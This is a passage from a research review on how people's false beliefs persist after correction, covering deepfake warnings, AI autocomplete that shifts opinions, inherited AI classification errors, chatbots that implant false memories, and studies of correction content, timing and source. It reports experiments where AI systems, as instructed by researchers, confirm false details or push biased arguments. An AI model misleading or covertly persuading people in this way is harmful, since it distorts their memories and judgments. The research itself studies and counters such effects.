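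After the specific warning, the residual share is (0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29), or 37 percent. After the general warning, it is 42 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly. These estimates are rough because the groups used to calculate them had only 34 to 48 people each.

Some viewers may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, which compared the specific warning with the control video, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so. Their average rating of Carter's guilt was 0.87, the same as for all warned viewers, compared with −0.40 in the control group. More than half of them cited the video when explaining why he was guilty. In the second experiment, 45 percent of the viewers who accepted either warning also cited the video.

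The third experiment replaced Carter with Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. Half of the 30 people who believed the warning still concluded from the video that she had eaten meat. This experiment had no group that saw the video without the confession, so it can't provide a residual share.

Believing the warning could mean only thinking that the video was "maybe" a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake can consistently think the speaker may be guilty. To exclude inattentive participants, the researchers dropped viewers who wrongly answered a question about a detail in the video, such as where the money was. This may also have raised the ratings, since anyone who stopped paying attention because the video was fake was more likely to be dropped.

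Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that their setup was confusing, because the man was fictional and the video of him was fake within the fiction. Some participants may have judged him the way filmgoers judge a character, who can be guilty even though the film is made up. The written explanations showed no sign of this, but the researchers can't rule it out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found similar results in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and all but a control group then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some viewers were warned just before the video that it had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. They thought the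 politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but still clearly more likely than the control group did.

In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. The unflattering introduction reduced the video's influence, but the warning made a larger difference when the witness seemed respectable, perhaps because there was more influence to remove. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction only roughly halved the video's effect. In the economics experiment, discrediting AI helped when a debunking of the article's content followed, but the deepfake viewers received no such debunking.

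### Why the results differ

A specific rebuttal might work where a general notice fails. The ChatGPT disclaimer had no detectable effect, while Costello and colleagues' claim-by-claim corrections more than reversed the change in belief. The deepfake results fit this pattern less well. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning lowered ratings of guilt about as much as the specific one, even though it didn't make viewers think the video was fake. The general warning also lowered ratings among viewers of the real video, so part of its apparent success came from making people trust genuine evidence less.

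Another experiment shows that a detailed rebuttal may not undo all the damage from a false claim. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake of the American politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Right after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted the statements point by point. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the footage was real, but it did not repair their opinion of the politician.

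Conversation may also help, because a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing something. Costello and colleagues did not compare their corrective conversation with a written correction, so their study can't show that the format mattered. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared the two for beliefs that no AI had planted, which were conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of Charlie Kirk. Among people who held these beliefs, discussing them with a language model reduced belief compared with discussing an irrelevant topic or reading a fact sheet. This doesn't establish that the exchange itself made the difference, because a conversation can be longer than a fact sheet and cover more of a person's objections.

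The evidence that video is harder to correct than prose is weaker. The residual shares for the deepfake (37 and 42 percent) fall within the range for the economics article (24 to 90 percent), and none of these experiments presented the same false claim as both video and prose.

The question researchers ask after the correction seems to matter more. Costello and colleagues asked whether the theory was true, which the corrective conversation had directly addressed. Clark and Lewandowsky asked whether Carter was guilty, a conclusion viewers had to draw for themselves. Hameleers and colleagues measured both kinds of response in one experiment, and the fact-check changed belief in the footage but not opinions of the politician. The choice of question can't fully explain the different results, though, since other studies have found that corrections affect direct and indirect measures about equally.

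The notices also gave people different reasons to change their minds. A deepfake label, like a bare retraction, removes evidence without showing that the accusation is false, so a viewer who completely discounted the video should be as uncertain about Carter as the control group was. A person who learns that the trails behind aircraft are contrails has a reason to become more sceptical than before. The negative residual shares in the conspiracy studies therefore don't contradict the positive ones for deepfakes, and the difference doesn't show that one group reasoned better.

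An explanation like the contrails also fills the gap that a retraction would otherwise leave. In the hit-and-run story, the politician was the only suspect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues think viewers kept relying on the video partly because the warning left the accident without a culprit, much as the empty closet left the warehouse fire without a cause. Participants in the conspiracy studies had an alternative from the start, because to qualify they had to describe reasons for doubting the theory as well as reasons for believing it. The correction could build on those doubts.

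These differences in the questions, the evidence and the alternatives fit the results better than the difference between text and video does, but they are explanations after the fact, because no experiment varied them one at a time. Costello and colleagues also told people that the AI might have deceived them, which an assistant correcting an honest mistake would have no reason to do. Their result may not carry over to a short message saying that a number in yesterday's answer was wrong.

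### After days or weeks

The experiments on the ChatGPT article, the chatbot's conspiracy arguments and the flagged deepfakes all ended within minutes of the correction or warning. Hameleers and colleagues followed their participants for a week. By the end, most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded, although the fact-check hadn't undone it at first. So if corrected participants no longer think badly of a politician, the reason may be the passage of time rather than the correction.

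*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested whether conversations with an AI had a lasting effect on misconceptions people already held. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) overlooks this study when it says nobody has tested whether a correction made in conversation with an AI still has an effect after days or weeks. Participants in the 2025 study discussed a misconception with an AI, read a textbook passage about it or had a neutral conversation with an AI. The researchers measured their beliefs again after ten days and after two months. The table shows how much less the first two groups believed the misconception than the neutral group did.

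| Correction | After 10 days | After 2 months | Share of the 10-day difference that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | 29.1 points | 19.95 points | 69% |
| Textbook passage | 16.9 points | 11.85 points | 70% |

The AI dialogue was significantly better than the textbook at ten days, by 12.2 points. At two months its advantage was 8.1 points, which the study could no longer confidently distinguish from zero. Both corrections kept about the same proportion of their effect (last column), so this is not evidence that the benefits of conversation fade faster.

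The effects of written corrections can also last a week or more. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that still improved the accuracy of people's beliefs two weeks later. The fact-checks in Ecker and colleagues' experiment still reduced reliance after a week.

It's much less clear whether such corrections affect beliefs about other subjects. In the study of the Trump and Kirk conspiracy theories, researchers also asked about different conspiracy theories one to two months later. Belief in these was lower in some analyses but not in others, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

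Being corrected also doesn't seem to make people better at spotting the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21 percent on average during the sessions, but when they judged new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start.

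None of these follow-ups examined a false belief that an AI had first created and then corrected. The effects of both the persuasion and the correction may fade, and the outcome depends on which fades faster. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first study finished almost 6 points below their starting belief. If the correction's effect faded first, their belief could rise back above its starting level within weeks. A follow-up could show which effect fades faster if it also included people who heard the false claim and received no correction until the end of the study. Delaying the correction would be hard to justify for conspiracy theories, but researchers could use a harmless false claim, such as a wrong figure for the number of air filters in a building.

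## Does the influence remain after the AI has shaped a person's own writing, memory or judgment?

An AI assistant that gave the wrong number of air filters can withdraw that number. But suppose it suggested phrases while the hospital manager wrote a memo about whether to change suppliers, and nearly all the phrases favoured changing. Every suggestion might have been true, and the manager chose which ones to keep and wrote the rest of the memo. If someone later finds that the assistant was biased, it has no particular claim to retract. Experiments have found that this kind of influence can affect people's opinions, their judgments in a sorting task and their memories of a crime. Only the experiments on opinions tried to undo it, and they seem to have told people little more than that the AI was biased.

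### Opinions people wrote themselves

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media. Those who did were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

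Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

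People who wrote with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote without help. The list had a smaller effect. About 30 percent of the people with autocomplete never accepted a suggestion, but their attitudes shifted too.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to track how far each person moved. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. People who wrote without AI kept their earlier opinions on average, while those with autocomplete moved towards the AI's side. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others straight after. Neither detectably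 reduced the shift, although with only a few hundred people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small reduction.

The debriefing does not seem to have rebutted the AI's arguments. Mor Naaman, the senior author, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that the team told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Neither his description nor the paper's abstract mentions a rebuttal.

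Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example of an argument that the debriefing did not rebut. When a participant typed "In my view", the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A specific correction could have added that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the death penalty does not in itself violate this ban. Learning that the AI opposes the death penalty gives the participant no reason to think the constitutional argument is wrong, so someone who found it convincing could reasonably go on believing it. If all the suggested arguments were sound, a good correction would have to supply the arguments the AI left out.

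People may also have seen no need to adjust their opinions. About three-quarters of those with autocomplete called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. In the study, 19 people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant, then watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking. The suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before people had worked out what to say, so they judged whether they agreed with the AI's points instead of thinking up their own. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could edit everything. One noticed having moved away from a neutral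 position but didn't mind, because any suggestion could be taken out again.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's earlier experiment. The more suggestions people saw about a topic, such as mental health, the more they wrote about it, even when the researchers excluded text accepted directly from the AI. People who never accept a suggestion may therefore still put the AI's ideas into their own words. But the model based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so some of this link could exist because people who wrote about a topic then got more suggestions about it.

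### Errors people went on making alone

It is hard to say what opinion someone ought to hold after using a biased writing assistant, but in a task with right answers, researchers can count the errors that remain. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to decide whether images of tissue showed an invented disease. Each image contained 2,500 dark or light cells, and participants only had to judge which colour was more common. More dark cells meant disease for half the participants, and more light cells did for the other half.

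Some participants also saw each sample labeled positive or negative, supposedly by an AI. The labels were correct except on the 10 of 60 samples with 40 percent dark and 60 percent light cells, where they were always wrong. None of these appeared among the first 10 samples, so that participants would have some trust in the AI before it made a mistake.

In the second of three experiments, 199 people classified 60 samples, some with AI help and some alone, and then all classified another 25 without AI. On the samples that the AI always got wrong, people who had its help made errors 35 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who worked alone. After the help stopped, the people who had received it still made errors 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the others. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37 to 33 percent when the AI was switched off.

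Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the labels may have been slow to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. The experiments also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and had never been labelled by the AI. People who had worked with the AI tended to classify these in the direction of its error. In the second experiment they did so an average of 2.9 times out of five, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone. Carelessness alone would not push answers in one direction, so people had probably learned something from the labels.

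In the second experiment, 58 percent of the participants the AI had assisted said they had noticed errors in its advice, as did about 81 percent of participants in the third. But noticing some errors is different from knowing that the AI mislabels every sample with slightly more light cells than dark ones. Nobody told participants this, so their later errors show that the AI's influence can remain after its advice stops, but not whether it remains after a retraction.

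In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task with warnings at the start. In one experiment with 198 people, some read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The warning roughly halved errors on the critical samples, both while the AI was on and after it stopped. A further experiment with 243 people added a group that read the warning but never had AI help. The table compares the results of this further experiment with those from 2023. The last column divides the excess errors after the AI stopped by the excess errors while it was on.

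| Group | Errors with AI | Errors after AI stopped | Errors without AI, at the same two stages | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, no warning | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | 45% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% | 58% |
| 2026, warning | 32% | 15% | 4%, then 6% | 32% |

The researchers conclude that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's errors when working without it. After the AI stopped, only the unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the previous one that the warning worked. Neither experiment showed that the warning stopped people from extending the AI's bias to the ambiguous samples.

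This warning may have helped more than the one about autocomplete because people who doubted a label could look at the cells again. A writer who is told that an assistant is biased has nothing so simple to check.

The effect also appears in other tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and working with the AI increased their own bias. Vicente and Matute cite a case study from outside the laboratory, by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

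### Memories of things that did not happen

A chatbot's questions can also change what people say they saw. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group took a memory test immediately afterward. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One question was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

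Some people answered these questions in an online form, and others answered a chatbot that only read them out. The rest talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that was told to confirm the false details and often elaborated on them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

The table shows how often people reported the five false details immediately afterwards and a week later.

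| Group | Immediately | After a week | Difference from control, immediately | Difference from control, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | | |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

Chan and colleagues stress that the number of false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot stayed the same for a week, and suggest that memories created by chatbots may be more stable. But false memories almost doubled in the control group, which never talked to the chatbot, so the difference between the groups shrank by about a third. The test may have misled the control group, because its questions mentioned the false details and a week later some people may have confused these with what they saw in the video.

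It is also uncertain how many of these answers were memories, because the researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale. Participants thought they were talking to a police chatbot, and some may have believed its supposed records without picturing a tattoo. Those participants should change their answer on learning that there were no records, but learning this may not change the answer of someone who now remembers a tattoo.

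Another experiment suggests that conversation has more influence than reading. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read a news article. Some then read a GPT-4o summary of the article or discussed it with the model, and half of these summaries and discussions included false details. People who talked to the misleading chatbot wrongly recalled the most details as part of the article. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

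The two studies found different effects on confidence. A week after watching the robbery video, people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was. In the article experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they recalled.

Neither study tried to undo the false memories, but psychologists have tried to undo ones implanted by human interviewers. *Unringing the bell* describes a successful debriefing after a study of this kind, as well as a procedure that Oeberst and colleagues evaluated. They interviewed people three times about plausible childhood events that the participants' parents had helped to make up. At the end of the third interview, they reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and explained how people reconstruct memories.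 Both steps help people to ask where a memory came from, and neither requires evidence about the event. After a misleading conversation with a chatbot, researchers could go further, because a transcript would show which details the chatbot had introduced.

### Is it ownership, or was the correction too weak?

People may stay influenced because they now regard the AI's ideas as their own. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that writers might change their attitudes to match what they have written, or infer what they think from it. Writing might also just make the AI's arguments easier to recall. According to the paper's abstract, easier recall is not enough to explain the influence, because a list of similar arguments had less effect than autocomplete.

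But the list differed from autocomplete in other ways. People saw the list once, before writing, and could skim it, whereas autocomplete suggestions kept appearing in the middle of their text and they had to decide what to do with each one. Autocomplete might therefore have had more influence because people paid more attention to it, whether or not they came to regard the ideas as their own.

An experiment in which an AI openly tried to persuade people offers some support for the ownership explanation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT discussed economic policy with 2,144 Americans and tried to change their minds. Some first read that its training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed, and this made it less persuasive. So a warning can work without rebutting the arguments when those arguments plainly come from someone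 else. But this warning tied the bias to people's political opponents, which is a stronger reason for distrust than a general request to be careful.

The influence may instead have remained because the corrections were too weak. The autocomplete debriefing seems only to have told participants about a bias, and the studies of classification and false memories included no correction. When chatbots had argued openly for false claims, specific rebuttals worked but a general disclaimer did not, so the debriefing might well have failed even if people felt no attachment to what they had written.

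So far, the evidence better supports weak corrections as the explanation. In the classification task, people kept making the AI's errors even though they had written nothing and had no position to defend. Ownership may still make opinions harder to correct, but no experiment has shown that it does.

An experiment could separate the two by giving writers and readers the same suggestions. Writers would use biased autocomplete. Each reader would write nothing and instead watch a replay of one writer's session, like those Bhat and colleagues used in their interviews, showing every suggestion and the finished essay. People in each group would then receive no correction, a notice that the AI was biased, or a specific correction that rebutted its bad arguments and supplied the good ones it had left out.

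The baseline should come from people who wrote without AI and then read the same specific correction, because the correction can change opinions by itself. For example, the suggestions might move writers and readers by half a point each. If the specific correction then brought readers to within 0.1 points of the baseline but left writers 0.4 points away, the likely reason would be writers' sense of ownership over what they wrote. If it brought both groups to within 0.1 points, and the notice of bias had helped neither, the earlier debriefing probably failed because it was too general.

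## Which kinds of correction work best on people, and who should give them?

The debriefing about the biased autocomplete may have failed because it told people so little. Other researchers have tested different corrections of the same false claim. Most used invented news stories or real headlines instead of AI mistakes, but a recent experiment had a chatbot give a wrong answer and compared three ways of correcting it.

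### What the correction should contain

Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, had 248 students read short messages about a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly. Near the end, four groups each read a different correction. The vaguest mentioned a correction without saying what had been wrong. Another named the error. A third said the passengers were middle-school children coming home from a field trip, and the fourth both named the error and said who the passengers were. Two other groups read no correction, and one of them had never read that the passengers were elderly.

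After an unrelated task of about ten minutes, students answered six open questions about the accident and one multiple-choice question on whether the passengers were young, middle-aged or elderly. A second experiment, with 258 students, used a story about a burglary in which an early message reported a stolen minivan.

| Correction | Answers implying elderly passengers, out of 6 | Residual share | Chose "elderly" | Said the minivan was stolen |
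|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | | 96.7% | |
| Vague notice | 2.78 | 102% | 95.6% | 66.0% |
| Names the error | 0.81 | 30% | 38.1% | 2.3% |
| Gives a replacement | 0.22 | 8% | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Names the error and gives a replacement | 0.20 | 7% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| None, and never read the claim | 0.00 | | 2.2% | |

The last column has no figures for the uncorrected groups because the paper's seem to be a mistake. They repeat the minibus percentages exactly, and no whole number of students in a group of 43 would give those percentages.

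The vague notice had no effect in the minibus story. It didn't tell readers what to stop believing, so this was a failure to communicate rather than what psychologists call continued influence. An AI product that announced it had "fixed an error in a recent answer" would leave its users in the same position.

Naming the error removed most of its influence, and giving a replacement removed nearly all of it, though the test somewhat favoured the replacement. Students who knew only that the passengers weren't elderly still had to choose an age, because "don't know" wasn't an option. Coders also gave no point to an open answer that mentioned both elderly people and children, so a confused student could look fully corrected.

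In the burglary story, naming the error was enough to stop nearly everyone from saying that the minivan had been stolen. This may be because learning that nobody stole the minivan settles the question, while learning that the passengers weren't elderly leaves their age unknown. The filter count is like the passengers' age, since a hospital manager who rules out 2,400 still doesn't know how many to buy.

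Debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) cites studies in which refutations worked better than bare retractions, and long refutations worked better than single sentences. Explaining how the source came to make the false claim seems to help less. In their experiments on the warehouse fire, Connor Desai and Reimers told some people that the false report was a deliberate deception and others that it was an honest mistake. Neither explanation made the correction detectably more effective than just saying the report was false.

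By explaining that it counted every filter twice, the assistant shows the manager how it went wrong and lets them work out that the true figure is half as large. An apology that blamed "a technical issue" would describe what went wrong but wouldn't let the manager work out the true figure.

Some guides to debunking recommend a "truth sandwich", which states the truth, then the false claim, then the truth again. The four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* compared corrections that began with the false claim to those that began with the fact, but none tested the whole sandwich. Three of the experiments also tested corrections that never repeated the false claim.

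Whether the fact or the false claim came first made little difference. Among 588 Americans who read about climate change, average scores on a set of belief questions ranged only from 3.50 to 3.64 out of 5 across the groups. People who read the false claim first estimated the scientific consensus at 77 percent, compared with about 88 percent in the other groups. However, among 197 students tested one or three weeks later, starting with the false claim reduced belief in it more than starting with the fact. Leaving out the false claim had no clear advantage, so an assistant can repeat "2,400" when it retracts the figure.

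### How large the effects are

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the claim less. With groups of equal size, this is a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. Rebuttals had a larger effect (0.38) than warnings given beforehand (0.16). Appeals to coherence, which make the correction part of a consistent account, had the largest effect (0.55), outperforming fact-checks and appeals to credibility. This fits the success of the replacement in the minibus story.

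The average combines a large effect for claims that researchers made up (0.48) with a much smaller one for real-world misinformation (0.14), or about 1.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. The minibus story is one of the made-up claims. The filter count is probably similar, because the manager had no opinion about filters before asking. When a chatbot repeats a popular health myth, its users may be harder to correct, because some of them already believed the myth.

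Other meta-analyses measure how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The remaining influence was small, with a correlation of 0.05 (about 0.1 standard deviations), and only just distinguishable from zero (p = .045).

Confusing these two quantities led to a dispute about whether corrections work at all on scientific topics. In 2023, Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded from a meta-analysis of 245 effects from 75 studies that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were "on average, not successful", with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this figure pooled two kinds of effect. They estimate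 that 35 percent of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

Simmons (2025) explains in *Meaningless Means #4* that the average combined reductions in belief, counted as positive, with beliefs that persisted, counted as negative. Suppose people score 2 if they never saw a claim, 8 if they saw it, and 5 if they also saw a correction. The correction removed 3 points and left 3, so the average of +3 and −3 is zero, even though the correction halved the claim's influence. When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect, corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39 standard deviations of the claim's influence.

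In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) describe their analysis as combining several approaches, including studies of belief updating and of continued influence, but that doesn't remove the arithmetical problem. Simmons warns against citing even the separate averages, because the studies behind them tested such different things. The same caution applies to the comparisons in the other meta-analyses. For example, studies that used appeals to coherence may also have used claims that were easier to correct.

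### How much one correction covers

An assistant that counted filters twice may have counted light bulbs twice too, but there is little evidence that correcting one mistake makes people doubt related ones.

Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, come closest to testing this. They showed American parents a mock Reddit thread about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer. One user claimed that the vaccine increases the risk of autoimmune diseases, and either an account called "AI_checker" or a human user corrected the claim. In some versions, another user then argued that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Parents rated both claims on a scale from 1 to 5, and higher scores in the table mean more accurate beliefs.

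| What parents saw | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| First claim, corrected by AI_checker | 3.53 | |
| First claim, corrected by a user | 3.34 | |
| Second claim added, uncorrected | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Second claim added, AI_checker repeats its first correction | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Second claim added, AI_checker rebuts it | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Second claim added, a user rebuts it | 3.50 | 3.61 |

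Only the parents who saw AI_checker correct the first claim, and saw no second claim, had significantly more accurate beliefs than parents who saw nothing (p = .04). Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became harder to change once the second claim appeared.

The scores don't support such a strong conclusion. Accuracy about the first claim was 3.53 without the second claim and between 3.42 and 3.50 with it. The three threads with a second correction did not differ significantly from the control group (p = .11), but this doesn't show that the first correction stopped working. The second claim seems to have persuaded nobody, because parents who saw it uncorrected were as accurate as those who never saw it. Since it had no apparent influence to remove, the experiment can't show whether correcting one claim helps with another, or whether a specific rebuttal would have helped more.

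Later misinformation on the same point can weaken a correction. In *One Dose Is Not Enough* (2023), about 470 people judged COVID-19 claims more accurately after seeing corrective infographics. Their accuracy then fell, mainly on claims for which they next saw misinformation. An assistant that withdraws a figure and later repeats it could lose much of the benefit of its correction.

Corrections can also make people doubt true statements. In the last experiment of *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, people who read only corrections of myths about a topic were less likely to believe true statements about it than people who had read nothing. The researchers suspect that the test itself contributed, since these people had seen only false claims about the topic. It would still be sensible for an assistant that lists its errors in a long answer to say which parts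 it has checked and found correct.

### When it should arrive

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines and asked them to rate each one's accuracy. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

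Tags shown after headlines reduced the number people misjudged by 25.3 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for tags shown alongside them. Tags shown beforehand had no consistent benefit. They increased mistakes by 6.6 percent in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7 percent in the other.

Brashier and colleagues think that a tag after the rating worked better than one beforehand because it acted as feedback on a guess, which made it easier to remember. If people kept false beliefs mainly because they resist changing their minds, the earlier tag should have worked better, since they had not yet formed a belief to change. The researchers expect a smaller advantage when people scroll without judging what they read, and chatbot users seldom write down how much they believe an answer.

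The advantage of showing tags afterwards also came largely from the true headlines. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, and the difference was not significant. Retractions deal only with false claims, so this experiment gives an AI company no good reason to publish an answer it already doubts and correct it later.

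In the headline experiment, the corrections given "after" a headline came within moments of it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective when time passes between the false claim and the correction, and when people have encountered the claim several times in between. Together, these findings suggest that an assistant should correct an answer as soon as it finds the mistake, while the user still remembers the answer.

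### Who should give it

Who gives a correction seems to make little difference to what people believe. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 Dutch participants misleading AI-generated images about climate change and immigration. Labels attributed the correction to an AI system, fact-checkers or other users, and their effects did not differ significantly overall. For images about immigration, labels attributed to other users worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. In the HPV experiment, the effects of corrections from AI_checker and the human user did not differ significantly either.

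None of these correctors had made the original mistake. According to Walter and Tukachinsky, corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. One possible reason is that people then don't have to decide which of two sources to believe.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested this with 120 people, who talked to a chatbot called Drew for about 15 minutes. After small talk about food and hobbies, Drew told them something false, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The participants rated how far they believed the claim, talked to Drew a little longer and then received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. Finally, they rated their belief again, as well as Drew's trustworthiness and expertise. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

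| Who corrected Drew | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that all three corrections worked equally well on belief and that only self-correction worked without damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment can't establish that the corrections worked equally well. Each group began with 40 people, and the statistics imply that the analysis included only 102 of the 120. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between Dr. Kerry's correction and Drew's runs from about −0.7 to 1.1 points. Dr. Kerry's correction could therefore have been better by more than a third of the whole effect, or somewhat worse.

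Every participant received a correction, so it is also unclear how much belief would have fallen without one. People who gave an unusually high first rating would tend to give a lower second one anyway. That probably can't explain a fall of almost 3 points, but it could obscure differences between the groups. Many people already believe that spinach is rich in iron, and every group heard Drew's claim, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost belief came from Drew. Participants also didn't rate the claim again after a delay.

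The evidence on trust is better. People rated their trust in Drew about 0.8 points higher after it corrected itself than after either external correction, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. But they rated Drew only at the end, and Drew made a mistake in every group, so trust may still have fallen when Drew corrected itself. A few participants in that group said they trusted it less than before.

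Sen and Lee also report that a bond with the chatbot makes its corrections more effective. In the self-correction group, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38), while the other groups showed almost no link. The difference from the Dr. Kerry group was only just significant (p = .045), and the same test against the web-page group gives a p-value of about .09. Sen and Lee advise designers to build rapport so that later corrections will work better, but they also cite research in which a social connection made people more susceptible to a chatbot's false claims, so rapport could make the original error more persuasive too.

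### Should people go on trusting an assistant that was wrong?

Sen and Lee count preserved trust in the assistant as a benefit of self-correction. That trust is a benefit only if the assistant deserves it, and people are poor at judging on their own whether it does.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often the model persuaded people in the fifth conversation. The table shows the results for people who were told the right answer after each conversation and for those who weren't.

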